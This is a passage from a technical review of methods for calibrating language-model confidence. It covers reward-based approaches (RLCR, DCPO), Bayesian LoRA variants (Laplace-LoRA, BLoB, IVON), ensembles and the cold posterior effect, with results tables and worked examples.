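| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
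| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifier is a second language model that learns to predict whether the first one is right. RLCR had slightly better ECE without a classifier, but its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower and its answers were much longer (249 tokens on average, against 92). Leaving out the written analysis at test time shortened the answers to 113 tokens but raised ECE to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unfamiliar sets. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis barely helped (its ECEs were 0.34 and 0.39), so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

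Only part of the gain carries over to unfamiliar tasks, where an average gap of 21 points remains. The model also assigns high confidence to contradictory answers, so its stated confidences in the different answers to one question can still add up to more than 100%. When trained on mathematics instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary reward, but was 1.6 points less accurate on them.

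### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR and decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), a method by Ma and colleagues, both teach confidence while the model is still learning the task. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) contrasts them with methods that calibrate a model only afterwards. DCPO drops RLCR's written analysis. It also drops the joint reward, because Ma and colleagues argue that such a reward pulls training in opposite directions.

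Their argument starts from an overconfident model whose right answers tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Moving probability towards right answers raises accuracy, but it also raises average confidence, which is already too high. A step that improves accuracy therefore opposes a step that lowers confidence. In their proof, the inner product of the two gradients (adjusted for how strongly each weight affects the policy) is

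−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

where ℓ is the calibration loss and c is now the average confidence. The derivative is positive for an overconfident model, so the gradients conflict if the covariance is positive too. That assumption barely held for the stated confidence of their own GRPO model. Its AUROC averaged 0.53 over five sets of mathematics problems and was below 0.5 on one of them.

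The proof also leaves out the effect of rising accuracy on the calibration loss. Suppose right answers have 90% confidence, wrong answers have 80%, and half the answers are right. Average confidence is then 85%, which is 35 points above accuracy. If accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 86%, but the gap shrinks to 26 points. Each point of probability moved from wrong answers to right ones adds one point to accuracy and at most one point to average confidence, because confidence lies between 0% and 100%. The conflict therefore arises only when the calibration loss treats accuracy as a fixed target. Training can then lower average confidence by favouring answers with low stated confidence, which are more often wrong.

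DCPO blocks this route by rewarding confidence separately from correctness. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens receive their own reward, which is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the share of right answers in the group of eight samples and the score of this particular answer, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Both rewards still change the same network, so the separation isn't complete.

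This confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, although the paper's theorem about optimal confidence assumes one. The reward is based on absolute error, which is smallest at the median of the targets. If six of a model's eight answers are right and it can't tell which, it does best by stating 87.5% confidence, 12.5 points too high. Using only the group's share of right answers as the target would remove this bias, but right and wrong answers to the same question would then have the same target.

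Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The results for stated confidence, averaged over the five sets, were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 with no loss of accuracy compared with the 60.4% that GRPO reaches when the prompt doesn't ask for a confidence. Its advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. On programming problems, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy (51.5% and 51.4%) and lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. But the models trained on programming and on mathematics were each tested only in their own subject, so these results don't show whether the gain holds on unfamiliar kinds of task.

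The evidence on whether to separate the two rewards is mixed. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. But in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, training only the analysis and confidence after ordinary RLVR gave an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, worse than the 0.03 from the joint reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may reinforce each other. The two studies used different models and tasks.

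### Calibrated statements from a narrow distribution

Training a model to state its confidence accurately doesn't make its answers more varied. In the example with indistinguishable questions, where A is right 60% of the time, RLCR gives an expected reward of 0.36 for answering A and 0.16 for answering B, if the model states its confidence truthfully. The best policy is always to answer A and state 60% confidence. That confidence is perfectly calibrated, but twenty samples all give the same answer, so agreement among samples still suggests certainty. DCPO has the same optimum for the answers, because its reasoning tokens receive the same reward as in GRPO. PPO-M and PPO-C don't reward variety either.

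Temperature scaling can restore variety when the answer is a single token and the software samples from the adjusted probabilities. In the earlier example where reverse KL raised A from 60% to 92%, a temperature of 5.9 restores the original 60 to 40 split but lowers the accuracy of a single sample from 58% to 52%. CFT also changes the probabilities from which the model picks a letter. For longer answers, a temperature this high would flatten every token's distribution, even where only one continuation makes sense, and the text would soon become garbled.

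## Does Bayesian inference over the weights give better confidence?

All the corrections in the previous section leave the model with a single set of weights. Bayesian inference instead treats the weights as unknown and averages the predictions of every setting that fits the training data. Variational inference applies here in its standard form because the training answers have an ordinary likelihood, so we don't have to construct one from a reward.

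### What one set of weights leaves out

Let θ stand for the weights and D for the training data. The Bayesian prediction for a new question x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the posterior p(θ | D) with a single setting of the weights θ. Its predictions therefore don't account for other weights that might fit the data equally well but give different answers.

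Suppose a fine-tuned model has log-odds of 3 for answer A on two questions, so it gives A a probability of 95% both times. One question resembles the training data, and its log-odds vary across the plausible weights with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other is unfamiliar, and the standard deviation is 3. Averaging the probabilities over the plausible weights leaves A at 95% on the familiar question but lowers it to 81% on the unfamiliar one. Temperature scaling would still give A the same probability on both questions, because it divides both log-odds by the same number.

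### A Gaussian around the trained weights

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which adds uncertainty about the weights after training. It works on the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter, A and B.

The method starts from an adapter trained in the usual way and measures how sharply the loss curves around its weights. It then approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on those weights, with covariance

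(F + λI)⁻¹

where the Fisher matrix F measures the curvature and λ is the precision of the prior. Weights that strongly affect the fit get a small variance, and weights that hardly matter keep nearly the variance of the prior.

The adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model have about 6 million weights, so the full covariance matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA uses a compressed form (KFAC) that keeps correlations within each thin matrix and drops those between matrices. To make a prediction, it replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. The Gaussian over weights then implies a Gaussian over the scores of the answer options. The software samples sets of scores from this second Gaussian, converts each set to probabilities and averages the probabilities.

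Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of short questions: two sizes of Winogrande (choosing a word to fill a gap), two sets of ARC science questions, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. They held out a fifth of the training questions to choose λ or a temperature. The averages over the six sets are:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.7% | 0.180 |
| One temperature | 75.7% | 0.064 |
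| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.048 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on five of the six sets, but temperature scaling alone removed about two thirds of the calibration error.

Part of the Laplace result also depends on the held-out answers. A version that treats only the output layer's adapter as uncertain had an ECE of 0.054 when Yang and colleagues used those answers to choose λ, and 0.158 when they chose λ from the training data alone, though the two experiments also stopped training at different points. The full version depended less on the held-out answers. On the smaller Winogrande set, it lowered ECE from 0.312 to 0.021 without them, while accuracy stayed at 67%.

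### Learning the spread during training

Laplace-LoRA can describe only the region around the weights that ordinary training has already chosen. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the variances during training. It gives every entry of A its own mean and standard deviation and keeps B as an ordinary matrix. Each training step draws a random A, computes the loss on the right answers, and adjusts the means and standard deviations. A KL term pulls the resulting distribution towards a Gaussian prior. The objective is an evidence lower bound, so training minimises a reverse KL, this time between distributions over weights.

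BLoB treats only A as random, because B starts at zero and noise in both matrices would make early training unstable. The entries of A are independent, so BLoB is a mean-field method. The changes to the full weight matrix are still correlated, because B mixes the same random entries of A into many weights.

On the same six sets, again with Llama 2 7B, the averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
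|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.7% | 0.181 |
| Three adapters, averaged | 77.3% | 0.193 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.8% | 0.118 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 78.7% | 0.121 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 77.6% | 0.051 |

Sampling the weights cuts BLoB's calibration error by more than half but loses about one point of accuracy.

Much of the overconfidence in these tests comes from too little data and too much training. The smaller Winogrande set has 640 training questions, so 5,000 steps of four questions each cover the set about 31 times. When Wang, Shi and colleagues made only five passes, with a higher learning rate, the ECE of plain fine-tuning on that set fell from 0.298 to 0.196 and accuracy hardly changed. Plain fine-tuning uses neither a reward nor a reverse-KL fit to a target over answers, so neither can be the cause of its overconfidence.

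### Small ensembles

A simpler approach is to train several adapters from different random starting points and average their predictions. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that this is practical because the adapters share one copy of the large model. Each adapter is optimised rather than drawn at random from the posterior, so the method is only loosely Bayesian.

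Averaging lowers confidence only where the members disagree. If three adapters each give answer A a probability of 99%, so does the ensemble. If one of them gives it 1% instead, the average falls to 66%. Members that have all memorised the same few hundred questions may disagree too rarely for averaging to help much. In tests by Yang and colleagues, using three adapters lowered average ECE from 0.198 to 0.152 and raised accuracy by one point. The *BLoB* tests gave mixed results on familiar questions. Three adapters had a slightly higher average ECE than one after 5,000 steps, but in the five-pass runs they lowered it from 0.162 to 0.125.

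*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) trained five adapters on Mistral 7B with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, which makes the pretrained model the prior. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared an ensemble with Laplace-LoRA on classifying sentence sentiment. The ensemble had better accuracy and a better Brier score and predicted more than ten times as fast, but Laplace-LoRA had a marginally lower ECE.

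### Newer methods and larger models

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, use an optimiser called IVON, which learns a variance for every entry of both A and B at almost no extra training cost. They compared it with the earlier methods on a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, and the same six sets:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.5% | 0.187 |
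| Laplace, with correlations | 79.2% | 0.082 |
| Laplace, without correlations | 76.4% | 0.199 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 0.054 |
| IVON, ten samples | 80.7% | 0.101 |

IVON was the most accurate, while BLoB was the best calibrated.

Some later methods simplify the posterior further. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a finished adapter, with one noise level for the whole model. The method searches for the highest level that lowers performance on a set of test questions by no more than a chosen margin. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, randomly switch off some of the adapter's few rank components instead of varying every weight. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report ECE reductions of up to 84% on models with 7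 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources.

The best independent comparison is less favourable to all these methods. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, a single temperature was competitive with BLoB and the training-free method at every size, and plain fine-tuning became better calibrated as the models grew. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods did better with small training sets, but all methods converged as the training set grew. Theory predicts this convergence, because more data leave fewer plausible settings of the weights.

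Samplawski and colleagues also criticise the standard tests. Fine-tuning raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on the harder ARC set only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the model had almost nothing left to learn there. They advise developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. The Bayesian methods did better in a test that used the model's uncertainty to choose which questions to label next, where all except Laplace-LoRA gave the right answers higher probability than plain fine-tuning and temperature scaling did.

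Combining the two corrections doesn't always help. *C-LoRA* (2025), which makes the adapter's uncertainty depend on the input, reports that adding a temperature raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.040 to 0.063.

### Too cautious on familiar questions?

Mean-field inference understates the uncertainty of correlated weights, but the theorem by Odgers and colleagues predicts that in linear regression it overstates the uncertainty of predictions on familiar inputs. The Laplace results above provide a rough test of this prediction. With the same λ, dropping all correlations from the Laplace Gaussian gives exactly its reverse-KL mean-field fit, because both keep each weight's precision.

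On the easier ARC set, the version without correlations had an ECE of 0.345 and got 19.5% of its answers wrong. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate to ECE. At least 0.15 of this version's ECE must therefore come from underconfidence. The version with correlations had an ECE of 0.151 and an error rate of 12.1%, so at least 0.03 of its ECE comes from underconfidence. The direction of the difference fits the prediction. But BLoB also assumes independence and had an ECE of 0.041 on this set, so the size of the calibration error depends heavily on how a method sets its variances.

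The same theory predicts overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and measured ECE on other questions:

| Test | Plain | Three adapters | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 0.126 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| ARC, harder set | 0.222 | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.096 |
| ARC, easier set | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| College chemistry | 0.217 | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
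| College physics | 0.296 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.183 |

BLoB answered 31.6% of the physics questions correctly. With four options, its confidence in its top choice is always at least 25%, so its ECE could be at most 0.07 if it were underconfident throughout. Its ECE was higher, so some of the error must come from overconfidence. BLoB's clear lead over Laplace-LoRA on familiar questions disappears on physics and the harder ARC set, as one would expect if the mean-field assumption that weights are independent made its posterior too narrow there. But Laplace-LoRA was overconfident on physics too, so this assumption can explain only part of the problem.

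All the Bayesian methods still did better than plain fine-tuning on the unfamiliar questions. Similarly, when Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, plain models stayed confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and the training-free method became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

### The cold posterior effect

Even an exact posterior over weights may predict poorly. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared posteriors of the form

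p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. T = 0.1 is a "cold" posterior, which counts every training example ten times and sharpens the prior to match. As T approaches zero, only the best-fitting weights remain, as in ordinary fine-tuning. (The τ of temperature scaling acts on answers instead.)

The networks that Wenzel and colleagues tested predicted best at low temperatures. A classifier of film reviews did best at T between about 0.01 and 0.2. An image classifier improved at temperatures below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 it predicted better than both the ordinary posterior (T = 1) and a single trained network. Lowering the temperature also reduced the image classifier's expected calibration error (ECE). Wenzel and colleagues therefore ask what use more accurate approximations are if the true posterior predicts poorly.

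Inaccurate sampling is one possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler against a more exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on small networks with artificial data. The two methods agreed, and T = 1 worked best. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) then applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to the real tasks. At T = 1, the film review classifier beat an ensemble of 50 networks. The paper attributes the effect to data augmentation, which means training on shifted and mirrored copies of images, and found no effect without it. Augmentation can't explain the original result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there.

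Another explanation is that the likelihood understates how reliable the labels are. Suppose people label an image correctly nine times out of ten, and the makers of a dataset keep only images on which three people agree. With two possible labels, the odds that a kept label is right are 9³, or 729, to 1. A likelihood based on one person's judgement gives odds of only 9 to 1, and setting T = 1/3 corrects this. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that such curation can explain only part of the effect.

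The prior may also be a cause. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random image classifiers from their prior, a typical one assigned the same few classes to every image. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) shows that curation, data augmentation or the prior can produce the effect alone, so there may be no single explanation.

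Odgers and colleagues add a cause that doesn't require a flaw in the model or data. In the earlier regression example, the mean-field variance on familiar inputs was 0.19, while the exact variance was 0.1. A temperature of T multiplies the fitted variance by T, so T = 0.53 corrects it. For inputs at right angles to the training data, the mean-field variance is also 0.19 but the exact variance is 1.9, so no single temperature corrects both because these inputs require T = 10.

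*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior effect always implies underfitting, because sharpening gives the data more influence. This may be why the adapter tests, whose plain models overfit, don't show a strong effect. Shrinking BLoB's posterior to its mean raised ECE from 0.051 to 0.121 but also raised accuracy by a point, so the best temperature may depend on whether a developer cares more about accuracy or calibration.

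### Long answers and reward training

Nearly all these calibration results are for single-token answers, and Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that BLoB needs further study on generated text. Laplace-LoRA is especially hard to extend to longer answers, because its linear approximation needs a derivative of every possible output with respect to every adapter weight. With 6 million weights, that is 24 million derivatives for a question with four options, but 192 billion for each token of an answer drawn from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

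Sampling methods can draw one set of weights, generate a whole answer with it, and repeat. Cong and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 3B on grade-school mathematics and took the most common of 32 answers. Accuracy was 66.9% after plain fine-tuning, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights and 68.7% with sampled weights. They didn't measure calibration in this test.

The adapters in these experiments learned from correct answers, not rewards. Averaging over weights could show where a reward-trained model had too little training data, but it can't remove a bias that all the plausible weights share. In the earlier example, raters' preference for familiar answers raised a model's confidence from 70% to 95%. If every plausible setting of the weights reflects that preference, the average is still 95%, and more ratings of the same kind only narrow the posterior.
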